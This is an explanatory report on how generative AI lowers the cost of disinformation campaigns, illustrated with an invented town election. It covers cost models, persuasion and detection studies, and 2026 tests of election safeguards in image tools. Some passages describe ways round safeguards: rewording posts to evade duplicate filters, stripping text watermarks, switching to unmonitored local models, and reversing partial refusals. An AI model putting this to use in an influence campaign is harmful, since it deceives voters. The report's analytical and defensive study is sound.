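# Generative AI and customised disinformation: what the models add, how simulations study it, and what has changed in practice

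## What a disinformation campaign needs, and where generative models enter

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, speech or video in response to a written instruction, or "prompt". Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, date the worldwide arrival of easy-to-use generative tools to late 2022, and concern about their use for political deception began at the same time. Organised deception on social media was already a trade by then, and campaigns used hired writers, fake accounts and software that posted on a schedule.

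### Misinformation, disinformation and influence operations

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who knows it is false or misleading. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does while hiding who is behind it.

Suppose a quarry company in Calder Mills, an invented town with 30,000 voters, wants the mayor to lose the next election and secretly pays a consultant to help bring that about. The consultant makes up a story that the polling station on Mill Road has closed and posts it under a false name, which is disinformation. A retired teacher believes the story and forwards it to the neighbours. The text is the same, but the teacher is spreading misinformation because he or she doesn't mean to deceive anyone. The whole campaign, with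 its hidden client and forty accounts under local-sounding names, is an influence operation. It would still be one if the accounts posted only accurate reports of burglaries, picked to make voters angry with the mayor. The DISARM Foundation's *FAQs* also state that information does not have to be untrue to be part of an influence campaign.

Sources define these terms differently. The DISARM Foundation, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of campaign methods, uses "misinformation" only for content that people spread without intent to deceive, and also uses "disinformation" loosely for influence operations in general. *Misinformation, Disinformation, and Generative AI* (Jaidka, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a third term, "mal-information", for true or false content that someone spreads to do harm. For counting, it is more practical to use "misinformation" in its wide sense, which covers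 false content whatever the intent, because a fact-checker can usually show that a post is false but rarely what its poster knew. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns* (2021), by analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats a disinformation campaign as an influence operation that covertly and intentionally spreads false or misleading information.

### What the models do

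A language model produces text one fragment at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment and adjusting its internal numbers after each attempt to make the right continuation more probable. Further training on instructions and good replies teaches it to answer requests. When a user types a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This basic process doesn't check the text against the facts, so false stories come out as fluently as true ones. The model can also produce false stories that nobody asked for. Farooq and de Vreese mention these "confabulations" as a source of misleading content in their own right, and a user who trusts one and posts it spreads misinformation even though nobody intended to deceive.

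Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. In the most common method, diffusion, developers add random noise to the pictures and train the system to remove it, using the caption as a guide. When a user supplies a new caption, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, producing a new image that looks like a photograph. Voice generators learn how written words map onto sound across many speakers. Given a short recording of one person, they can turn any script into speech that sounds close to that person's voice. A "deepfake" is a product of such tools that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did.

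### Affordances

Researchers often describe what these tools offer as their "affordances". The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun, and in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult, so a ledge that suits one may not suit the other. The same object can also have several uses. In Gibson's example, a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall.

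Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in a 1988 book and came to regret how it spread. In *Affordances and Design*, Norman writes that he should have used the term "perceived affordance", because designers care whether users see that an action is available to them. Researchers who study politics then applied the word to social media. Bossetta (2024), in *The Problems with Social Media Affordances and Digital Political Campaigning*, gives visibility and anonymity as examples of what a platform may afford its users. Nagy and Neff (2015) complained that communication research had no clear definition of the term, and proposed "imagined affordance" to include what users and designers expect of a technology, whether or not they are right.

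An affordance, in simple terms, is something a tool makes possible or easy for a particular user. As in Gibson's account, generative AI's affordances depend on the user, so a state agency with two hundred native-speaking writers gains less from a fluent text generator than a lone activist who barely knows the language. According to *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), strong propaganda capabilities are within reach of small organisations and even individuals with ordinary hardware. Gibson's affordances also don't depend on the user's purpose, and the same model can help people who study propaganda. In *LLM-Powered Agent-based Framework for Misinformation and Disinformation Research*, Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and Ruipérez-Valiente (2023) propose having language models play the users of an artificial social network, where researchers can release a campaign and watch it. In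 work introduced by Farooq and de Vreese, journalists and computer scientists had a model analyse disinformation narratives. Its analyses agreed well with those done by hand, though it tended to read too literally.

The same tools can serve both attack and defence. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues warn that someone could use their framework to find out which attack would do most to swing a vote. So far, research has focused much more on the threat than on defence. Of the 314 publications up to the end of 2024 that Farooq and de Vreese found, about 40 per cent dealt chiefly with the impacts of false content and about 4 per cent with AI as a remedy.

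### A campaign in four phases

DISARM, a catalogue maintained by the DISARM Foundation, is the closest thing to a standard description of how disinformation campaigns work. According to the foundation's *DISARM Framework*, work on it began in 2017, and volunteers launched it in 2019 under the name AMITT. It was modelled on a cybersecurity catalogue of hacking methods. Debunk.org's guide *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* counts 16 tactics (goals that an operator pursues) and 391 techniques (concrete actions) in version 1.6.1, across four phases (plan, prepare, execute and assess). Writing text with AI is only one of the 391 techniques, coded T0085.001, and a campaign involves much more than writing. The phases serve as a checklist, and real operators move back and forth between them.

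**Plan.** The consultant in Calder Mills has to find out what the quarry company wants, turn that into objectives and study the audience. One objective might be to cut the mayor's support among older voters in the two wards around the town clinic. Before 2022, staff would have spent weeks studying local Facebook groups, past election results and census tables, and perhaps run a small poll. A language model can now sort ten thousand comments by grievance in an afternoon and draft a profile of each group of voters. Its output may include a grievance that nobody in the town has, so someone who knows the town still has to check it, and the client still has to choose the goal and provide the money.

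**Prepare.** The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Tactics* lists six tasks for this phase: develop narratives, develop content, establish accounts and other assets, make them look legitimate, fit content to specific audiences, and choose channels. The consultant chooses the story that the mayor has secretly agreed to close the clinic. In older campaigns, writers composed each post, a designer made the pictures, and other staff gave every fake resident a name, a face and some months of harmless chatter. A generative model can do most of this work. It can tell the clinic story in three hundred different voices, produce a fake photograph of a "closed" sign on the clinic door, and write the chatter.

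Generative models cannot so easily supply the accounts a campaign needs. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) lists access to the platforms and the creation of credible personas with enough reach as possible roadblocks. Even a very good forgery is likely to reach few people if it is posted from a new account with no followers. Real campaigns also use AI for only part of the work. Debunk.org found that, before Lithuania's 2024 presidential election, a false persona posed as a reporter from the news outlet Meduza and lured candidates into online interviews. The operators translated the interviews with AI, dubbed them into Lithuanian and posted them on YouTube. AI helped with the language, but the operation depended on impersonating a reporter.

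**Execute.** The consultant tries the story in one neighbourhood group, then releases it widely, floods other groups with it, harasses people who object, perhaps calls a protest outside the clinic, and works to keep the accounts active. Staff used to paste the same message from dozens of accounts or have simple bots do it. Identical messages are easy to spot, and the countermeasures that Pastor-Galindo and colleagues take from DISARM include limiting how fast they spread. The consultant can get round this by having a model reword every copy. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, documents the practice under the name "AIPasta".

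A model can also answer hostile comments in character at any hour. In a more automated campaign, many AI-run accounts would coordinate and adapt with little human direction. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Badji and colleagues (2026) distinguish such "swarms" from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed networks of false personas. They see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

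**Assess.** This phase has a single tactic, which is to judge how well the action worked and use the findings next time. People used to count likes and shares, skim the comments and, if the budget allowed, pay for a survey. A model can process every reply, separate the angry ones from the persuaded ones and rewrite the next day's posts to suit. The consultant will learn a good deal about what draws replies, but it is much harder for anyone to learn whether the clinic story moved any votes.

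Other researchers divide the same process differently. Jaidka and colleagues follow the content through a life cycle of creation, dissemination and consumption, and focus on why consumers choose, believe and pass on what they see. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, adapt the "kill chain" of cybersecurity, which lists the stages of an attack to show defenders where they can interrupt it. Their five stages are reconnaissance (profiling targets), weaponization (making the content), delivery, exploitation (the effect on people's minds) and post-exploitation (avoiding blame). They offer this list as a way to organise defences and do not claim that campaigns go through the stages in order.

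Both schemes include a separate stage for the audience, but DISARM does not, because it describes what operators do. An analyst could code every technique used in Calder Mills and still not know whether any resident believed the story.

### The added effect

Generative AI can make every phase of a campaign cheaper without making the campaign more successful. The important measure is its added effect, Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the campaign's outcome with the models and Y₀ is the outcome the same campaign would have without them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one campaign, so researchers have to estimate the missing one through experiments, comparisons or simulation.

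The answer also depends on which outcome Y stands for, as some made-up figures show. Suppose the consultant, working by hand, puts out 200 posts about the clinic, and these reach 6 per cent of the town's 30,000 voters, or 1,800 people. If 2 per cent of those people come to believe the story, and one in six of the new believers changes their vote, the campaign gains 36 believers and changes 6 votes. With a model, the consultant puts out 5,000 posts, but reach rises only to 8 per cent because the forty accounts still have much the same followers. If the other rates hold, 2,400 people see the story, 48 believe it and 8 change their vote, so 25 times as many posts change two more votes.

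Now suppose that the model also makes each message twice as convincing. The campaign then produces 96 believers and 16 changed votes, an added effect of ten, which could matter in a very close race. So a gain in persuasiveness may have a greater effect than a large gain in volume, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other. Some researchers go further and argue that disinformation is limited by people's appetite for false stories rather than by the supply. But if the quarry company could not have afforded a campaign without the models, Y₀ is no campaign, and everything the campaign achieves counts as added.

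Volume, reach, belief change and behaviour also have to be measured in different ways. Volume is the number of posts. Reach is the share of the audience that sees the content, and platforms usually hold the best data on it. To measure belief change, researchers have to ask people whether they agree with a claim and compare those who saw the content with similar people who did not. Behaviour means turnout, votes or purchases, and researchers cannot see how individuals voted because ballots are secret. A result on one measure does not imply a result on the next. The rumour about Mill Road could keep a supporter of the mayor at home without changing their opinion of anyone, and the people most ready to believe the clinic story may be those who were never going to vote for the mayor.

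Published figures often record whether AI-generated content exists, which comes before all four. Farooq and de Vreese cite an analysis of 50 countries that held national elections in 2024, in which 80 per cent had cases of AI-generated content about the election. The analysts described 69 per cent of those cases as having a negative impact, for instance by spreading misleading narratives, but this doesn't show how many people saw them or whether they changed any voter's mind. *Generative Propaganda* describes the use of AI that year to convince people of invented events as limited compared with what researchers had expected. The two findings are compatible because the 80 per cent figure includes countries with only a few cases as well as those with many.

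In real campaigns the later links are hard to measure. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues point out that disinformation mixes with ordinary news and talk, which makes its impact difficult to isolate. If the mayor of Calder Mills loses by 300 votes, the clinic story will be one of several possible explanations, and the state of the roads will be another. They also note that investigators seldom have a reliable record of who ran a campaign or what it was meant to achieve.

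## Producing false text, images, voices and video

In the made-up figures for Calder Mills, a language model lets the consultant put out 5,000 posts about the clinic, up from 200 written by hand. How much that helps depends on what a usable post costs, whether readers think a person wrote it, and whether it persuades them. Researchers have measured all three for text.

### Text

Drafting takes the least effort. The user specifies a claim, a speaker and a length, and the model writes the rest. It also makes up details the user didn't supply, such as a patient's age or street, and local residents will notice if the street doesn't exist.

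Language models have made it easier to reword one claim many times. Before them, operators who didn't want to pay writers could paste identical messages ("copypasta") or use "spintax", a template with interchangeable words. A spintax sentence with five slots and three options for each gives 243 versions, but they all have the same structure. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as easy to detect once someone has seen several of the messages. A language model can change the order of the points, the tone and the supposed speaker as well as the words, so two versions may have no phrase in common.

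Translating with a current model also lets an operator avoid the language errors that can give away foreign propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found typing errors and bad grammar in English-language articles they collected from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns. Only 52.4 per cent of American readers thought these articles were well written.

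A user can get a model to imitate a news style by giving it a few articles as examples. The model then writes a new article in that style, with a headline, a place name and a quotation from an official who may not exist.

### What a usable post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a propagandist saves money by using a model. In Musser's main scenario the model writes drafts and a person approves, lightly edits or discards each one. The cost of one usable post is then

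C = (g + r) / p

where g is the charge for generating one draft, r is the cost of the time a person spends reviewing it, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by p spreads the cost of the discarded drafts over the ones that go out. At p = 0.5, every usable post bears the cost of two drafts.

Without a model, a post costs the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written in an hour. Musser took both figures from press reports on Russian operations, where wages ran from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost was $0.44 a post. Musser then assumed that people review drafts two to ten times as fast as they write. At those rates, a model starts to save money, on average, once about a quarter of its drafts are usable. If three-quarters are usable, it cuts the cost by about two-thirds and saves more than $3 million over ten million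 posts. By Musser's estimates from Twitter's disclosures, several governments had already posted on that scale, including Serbia and Saudi Arabia with about 17 million posts each. The review speed is the least certain figure, because it comes from studies of programmers who used AI to write code.

Output prices have fallen since then. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Musser's price for OpenAI's GPT-4 works out at $60 per million output tokens. In September 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs 50% or more* (Franzen, 2026) listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. The stronger GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-comparison site ModelIndex.

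Suppose the consultant in Calder Mills pays a writer $20 an hour to produce ten posts, so each hand-written post costs $2. Reviewing a model's draft is six times as fast as writing a post, which is the middle of Musser's range, so the writer can review one draft a minute at 33 cents each. Each draft takes 500 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens of output, and three in four are usable.

| Method | Generation, per draft | Review, per draft | Cost per usable post | Review as share of cost |
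|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writer | none | none | $2.00 | none |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.0080 | $0.333 | $0.455 | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.0020 | $0.333 | $0.447 | 99.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0001 | $0.333 | $0.445 | 99.97% |

Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna, but using it adds only about one cent to the cost of a post. A reviewer paid $20 an hour costs more than an Astra draft after a second and a half of work, and one paid $1.41 an hour does after about twenty seconds. Some models also bill for long reasoning before the answer, but an Astra draft with 2,000 tokens of output instead of 100 would still cost only about 8 cents.

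The quality of the drafts matters much more than their price. If 60 per cent of Luna's drafts were usable and Astra's share stayed at 75 per cent, a Luna post would cost 56 cents and an Astra post 46 cents.

The consultant would pay writers $10,000 for 5,000 usable posts, or pay about $2,300 for Astra and 111 hours of review. Without review, 5,000 Astra posts would cost $40, but about 1,250 would be unfit to use. Musser thinks unreviewed posts could still suit a campaign meant only to distract people, where the quality of any one post hardly matters. A second model could do some of the checking and lower r, though it might miss the same mistakes.

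These savings apply only to content. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts, so a campaign that cuts the cost of its posts by three-quarters saves a smaller share of its budget.

A company that sells access to a model can also look for misuse and ban the users it catches. Musser assumed that getting round a ban takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If the company catches fewer than one draft in a thousand, the cost to the operator is minimal. If it catches one in ten, writing by hand becomes cheaper. Operators can also switch to a model that they download and run themselves, which the company can't monitor. If that model performs nine-tenths as well as the company's, even ideal monitoring of the company's model adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

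### Real propaganda against model-written versions

Goldstein and colleagues tested whether generated text could persuade people, using six of the articles they had collected, each between 151 and 308 words long. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, one or two sentences stating the article's main point and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects. The model wrote three new articles per topic, 18 in all.

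In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person first said how much they agreed with the main points of four of the articles without reading them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics, either an original or a GPT-3 version, and answered the same question about each.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main point |
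|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, only the 16 articles that made the intended point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, after a fluent speaker improved the prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, improved prompt and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

The last figure probably overstates the model's performance. The researchers chose the best articles using the survey's results, whereas a propagandist would have to choose before publishing. Taking the highest of three noisy measurements also exaggerates how good the chosen article is.

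GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than those by the campaigns' own writers, and about as persuasive when a human helped a little. Any added effect for these operators would therefore have come from lower cost and higher volume. For an activist with no writers, Y₀ is no article, and the added effect among people who read one is 19.1 percentage points.

The study measured the 19.1-point change immediately after survey participants read an article they had been given. Most people who come across propaganda online give it less attention, and the study did not measure how long the change lasted. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to produce propaganda at least as persuasive.

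### Telling machine text from human text

Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, recruited 2,340 people in Britain in 2024 to judge whether items of election disinformation were written by a person or an AI model. Each participant saw the output of one model mixed with an equal number of items by people. The items covered four parts of a campaign: the opening of a news article, account biographies, posts and replies. Text from nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time. Meta's Llama 3 scored highest at 62 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59 per cent. Text from two models passed as human more often than text written by people.

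These participants had an easier task than ordinary readers because they knew that some of the items came from AI and saw 15 from the same model at each stage, which gave them a chance to notice its patterns. Posts and replies were the easiest to pass off as human writing. Models were least convincing when writing about a false change of voting date, set in London and shown to Londoners. This is consistent with the idea that models are weak on local detail, though this experiment also differed from the others in topic and political slant.

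In the 2026 study by Loth and colleagues, 504 people read news fragments by human writers and seven models, and judged whether each was written by a machine and whether it was fake. They recognised AI text 58.4 per cent of the time and fake news 68.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more suspicious than others but hardly more accurate.

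Slower answers seemed to be more accurate. Participants who answered within 34 seconds were right about a fragment's origin 47.8 per cent of the time and about its truth 67.3 per cent, compared with 56.4 and 74.1 per cent for slower answers. Over a session, accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2 per cent in the first ten answers to 60.9 per cent in answers 21 to 30, while accuracy on origin stayed near 56 per cent. If this holds up, a large number of posts could wear readers down even when no single post is convincing. Loth and colleagues call both patterns exploratory, because their analysis didn't allow for differences between participants or for people who dropped out. Accuracy on origin was also below the overall 58.4 per cent for both fast and slow answers, so the figures probably cover different sets of fragments.

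The models in both studies came out in 2024 or earlier, and readers are probably worse at recognising text from the models of late 2026. But recognising AI text doesn't tell a reader whether it is true. The town clerk in Calder Mills may use a model to write an accurate notice about the polling station, and the consultant can write the false one by hand. Participants in Loth and colleagues' study recognised AI text least often when it was truthful, at 44.6 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

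A model's refusal to write the text is another possible barrier. Williams and colleagues sent their 13 models 2,200 requests for campaign material, without trying to trick them. Only three models refused more than a tenth of the requests in any scenario. Two of those three also refused some harmless questions about elections. All three refused more often when the supposed writer was right-wing than left-wing, and more often when the target was a woman or a Labour politician. These requests are hard to screen partly because much of the material looks innocent by itself. A short reply that agrees with a complaint about an MP could come from anyone, and the model has no information about the campaign it belongs to.

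### Images, voices and video

An image generator can work from a written description, an existing picture, or both. It can invent a scene or alter a real photograph. The second is often more useful to a forger. If the consultant adds a "closed" sign to a real photograph of the clinic in Calder Mills, the door, the brickwork and the car park will all be right.

Just before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to "save your vote" for the general election. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes this as the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to keep Americans from voting. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a political consultant hired a New Orleans street magician to make the audio, and that the magician said it took 20 minutes and cost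 $1.

Video generators can start from a description, from a still picture that becomes the first frame, or from real footage in which they replace a face or fit the lips to new speech. They have to keep faces, hands and shadows consistent from frame to frame. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, and an error in any of them can reveal that the clip is fake.

The cost formula also applies to pictures, and Musser suggests that r would then include any touching-up by a designer. But a campaign needs far fewer pictures than posts, so the saving on each picture matters less. The bigger change is that people with no photo-editing skills can now make them.

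People who read that the mayor will close the clinic have to decide whether to trust the writer. If they also see fabricated evidence, such as a photograph of the signed order or a recording of the mayor discussing it, it seems to them that they have checked the claim directly.

A photograph is weaker evidence when anyone can fake it. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a resident thinks a closure has a 5 per cent chance of being real, then sees a photograph of the closure order. If such a photograph would appear 50 per cent of the time when a closure was real and 1 per cent of the time when it wasn't, seeing it should raise the odds fifty-fold, and the probability to 72 per cent. If easy fabrication increases that 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the photograph should raise the odds only five-fold, and the probability to 21 per cent.

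A forger gains most from residents who still judge documents by how likely forgery used to be. Residents who have adjusted are harder to fool, but they also trust a photograph of a genuine order less, which helps any politician who wants to deny the order. But a forged order is easier to disprove than a rumour because it has a date and a signature, and the town clerk can look for it in the records.

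### Cheap fakes

People could fabricate evidence long before generative AI. A "cheap fake" is misleading material made with ordinary tools or none, such as old footage with a new caption, a slowed-down speech or a sentence cut in half. For the clinic story, a photograph of a locked clinic door in another town would be enough.

A real photograph reused out of context costs nothing, and tools that look for signs of AI will find none because the picture is real. But a fact-checker who searches for matching images may find the original, along with its true date and place. A generated picture has no original to find, and the forger can fit it exactly to the story, but it may carry a hidden mark from the company whose tool made it.

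Older methods of spreading disinformation were often enough in 2024. PolitiFact concluded that AI did not drive the spread of two major falsehoods in the last weeks of the American presidential campaign, including the invented story about pet-eating. The cloned Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated the tactic. The Atlantic Council (2024), a think tank in Washington, judged that October that few deepfakes had had the impact observers feared, and that people treated most of them more like memes than credible evidence. The 2024 record suggests that rumours can succeed without much help from AI, but it is weaker evidence of what current tools can add, because image tools have improved a good deal since then.

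### The Brennan Center's tests of 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes a first round of tests between February and August and a second in October.

In the text part of the first round, the researchers put common election falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines, to six chatbots. All six consistently declined to endorse them, even under pressure, but made some factual errors in their rebuttals. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

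The results for images were much worse. All six image generators in the spring test produced fake election material, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The fakes included a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that when the same six were retested in October, one company had clearly improved, two tools had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest had changed little.

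| Image tool | First round, 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made only cartoon-style pictures of election fraud |
| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with no visible watermark, but kept an invisible one |
| Meta AI | Refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
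| The other three | Made fakes | Changed little |

Some refusals were only partial. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, but a faster version removed the label on request. OpenAI had closed that gap by October. Runway's video tool produced the scene the testers described but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and Gemini then put the ballots back. Ahmed argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a substitution that anyone can reverse.

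It is hard to tell whether safeguards have weakened over the longer run. *Fake Image Factories*, an earlier report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested 40 prompts on four image tools before the 2024 election and got election disinformation in 41 per cent of cases. The Brennan Center's six out of six is the number of tools that produced at least some fakes, so it isn't comparable with a share of prompts. Companies' own figures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the two main parties' candidates in the month before that election (Greene and colleagues, 2025), but this doesn't show how many people then got their picture from another tool.

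The Brennan Center's researchers also asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. A similar failure had already occurred outside a research setting. RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report about a fake photograph of a Philippine politician that drew more than a million views. A web developer had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator, and one of Google's AI tools failed to recognise it as fake.

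Chatbots also do badly with real pictures. The Tow Center at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists, and none reliably identified where the pictures came from (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, CJR). A chatbot assesses a picture by its resemblance to others. Unless it is connected to a detector, it has no record of what its own company's generator has produced.

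### Watermarks and detectors

Companies mark AI-generated images in three main ways. A visible label is easy to understand but can be easily cropped out. Metadata is a record attached to the file that names the tool and the edits, and many companies use a shared standard for it called C2PA. A screenshot of the image does not keep this record. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes spread through the pixels that a matching detector can find. It often survives cropping and compression, though a determined user may be able to damage it.

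If a detector finds the mark that a company's AI tool adds to images, that is good evidence that the tool made or altered the image. It doesn't show that the image is misleading, since the tool could have been used to brighten a genuine photograph. A missing mark shows very little, because the image may come from a tool that adds none, someone may have removed the mark, or the picture may be a real one with a false caption.

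In August 2026, California and the European Union both brought in rules requiring companies to offer the public a detector for content made with their tools. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on a check of 13 providers by Indicator, a publication on digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS. Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found in October that most chatbots were not checking for the labels that California requires.

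Other detectors estimate from the picture itself whether AI made it, without needing a mark. They can miss AI-generated images and flag authentic ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five leading tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Together the tools labelled 13.33 per cent of authentic images as AI-generated, and the worst tool mislabelled 40 per cent.

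Because most pictures are real, a tool with an error rate of 13 per cent can give more false warnings than correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 images in circulation came from AI and a tool caught 45 of them, it would also flag about 127 of the 950 real ones at NewsGuard's average rate. Only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. A politician who wanted to disown a genuine photograph would have a fair chance of finding a tool that labelled it fake.

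Developers can also watermark text by making the model slightly favour a secret half of its vocabulary at each step. Ordinary writing would use that half about 50 per cent of the time, and marked writing might use it 70 per cent of the time. The difference is easy to detect in an article of 400 tokens, which would have 280 favoured tokens where chance predicts 200, an excess of eight standard deviations. A post of 40 tokens would have 28 instead of 20, an excess of only about two and a half standard deviations. A threshold low enough to catch the typical marked post would also flag roughly 8,300 of every million posts written by people. The consultant could remove most of the signal by having a different model reword the text, and a model that the consultant runs at home need not add a watermark at all.

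## Tailoring messages to groups and individuals

Tailoring means fitting a message to a group or to one person, using information about them. Researchers also call it personalisation or, in politics, microtargeting. The consultant in Calder Mills, for example, could give pensioners a version of the clinic story about the forty-minute bus ride to the next doctor, and parents one about a feverish child on a Sunday night.

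Tailoring political messages to voters became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 American presidential election. Its chief executive claimed that the firm had swayed voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, judge that the firm most likely exaggerated its success. Writing a separate advertisement for each type of person used to be slow, but language models have removed most of that work.

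### From data to response

Tailoring has five steps: obtain data on the audience, infer people's traits or views, write a version for each target, deliver it to the right person, and measure the response. Language models make inferring and writing much less work, but they help far less with obtaining data, delivering messages and measuring the response accurately.

Campaigns get data from voter files, polls, public records and companies that sell personal information. More than 70 political parties hired a Dutch foundation that combined poll results with other data, such as municipal records, to locate supporters and potential supporters, according to *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*. A language model can merge and tidy such records, but it can't supply facts that nobody has collected. If a campaign asks a model what a resident thinks of the mayor and there is no information about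 that resident, the model can only guess.

Software could infer people's traits from their data well before ChatGPT. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 327 studies which concluded that many demographic characteristics can be reliably inferred from personal data. They also cite research in which a program given 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. With a language model, a consultant with no training in statistics can paste in a resident's public posts and ask for a profile. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, note that algorithms predict openness and extraversion from Facebook posts better than conscientiousness and agreeableness.

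A model can write a tailored message from a one-sentence instruction. Matz and colleagues used prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". But checking a draft still takes far more work than generating it, and sending 1,800 voters a personal message each means reviewing 1,800 drafts instead of one generic post.

Each version then has to reach the people it was written for. If the consultant's accounts post every version in the same neighbourhood group, pensioners will also see the parents' version, and someone may compare the two. To keep the versions apart, the consultant needs targeted advertising on a platform, or a list of email addresses or phone numbers. The platform can reject the advertisement or close the account.

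Measuring the response is harder still. To find out whether tailoring works, the consultant would have to give a generic version to some voters and a tailored version to others, chosen at random, and then ask both groups what they believe. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about

n = 16 × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers (how widely they vary) and δ is the difference to detect. Suppose σ is 25 points on a 100-point scale. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 400 people per group. Detecting half a point takes 40,000 per group, and Calder Mills has only 30,000 voters. Asking people for their views beforehand as well would reduce the number, but a local campaign still has little hope of learning whether a small gain from tailoring is real.

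### A language, a group or one person

Translating a message is the simplest way to tailor it and can have the largest effect. A voter who reads only Polish can't read the English clinic story, so any effect the story has on that voter comes from the translation. Translation also needs little data, since the consultant only has to know where Polish speakers talk to each other.

Tailoring a message to a community or an age group changes the examples, the tone and the supposed speaker. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes tests in which Menz and colleagues got models to write false health claims for different demographic groups, with invented testimonials from patients and clinicians and citations that looked scientific. As the review points out, these tests don't show whether the tailoring makes the claims more persuasive.

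A message tailored to one person uses that person's age, party, personality or stated opinions. This requires a private channel and more data than other kinds of tailoring. Most experiments have tested this kind.

### What the increment is worth

A tailored message's total effect is the effect a good generic message would have had plus the increment from tailoring. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a generic clinic story lowers support for the mayor by 5 points on a 100-point scale among the people who see it, and that tailoring adds 0.5 points. A consultant could truthfully tell the quarry company that tailored messages move voters by 5.5 points, although 5 of those points require no personal data. In the earlier example, 5,000 posts changed 8 votes. If the number of votes changed rises in proportion to the effect, tailoring would increase it to 8.8.

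Let g be the generic effect, d the increment, c the cost of putting a message in front of one voter, and k the extra cost of tailoring it. Tailoring lowers the cost of each point of belief change when (c + k) / (g + d) is less than c / g, which simplifies to

k / c < d / g

Here d / g is one tenth, so tailoring pays only if it costs less than a tenth as much as delivery. The table assumes delivery costs 10 cents a voter, 1,800 voters see a message, and drafting and review cost the same as for GPT-6.2 Astra's posts in the earlier example. It also assumes versions for groups gain as much as versions for individuals.

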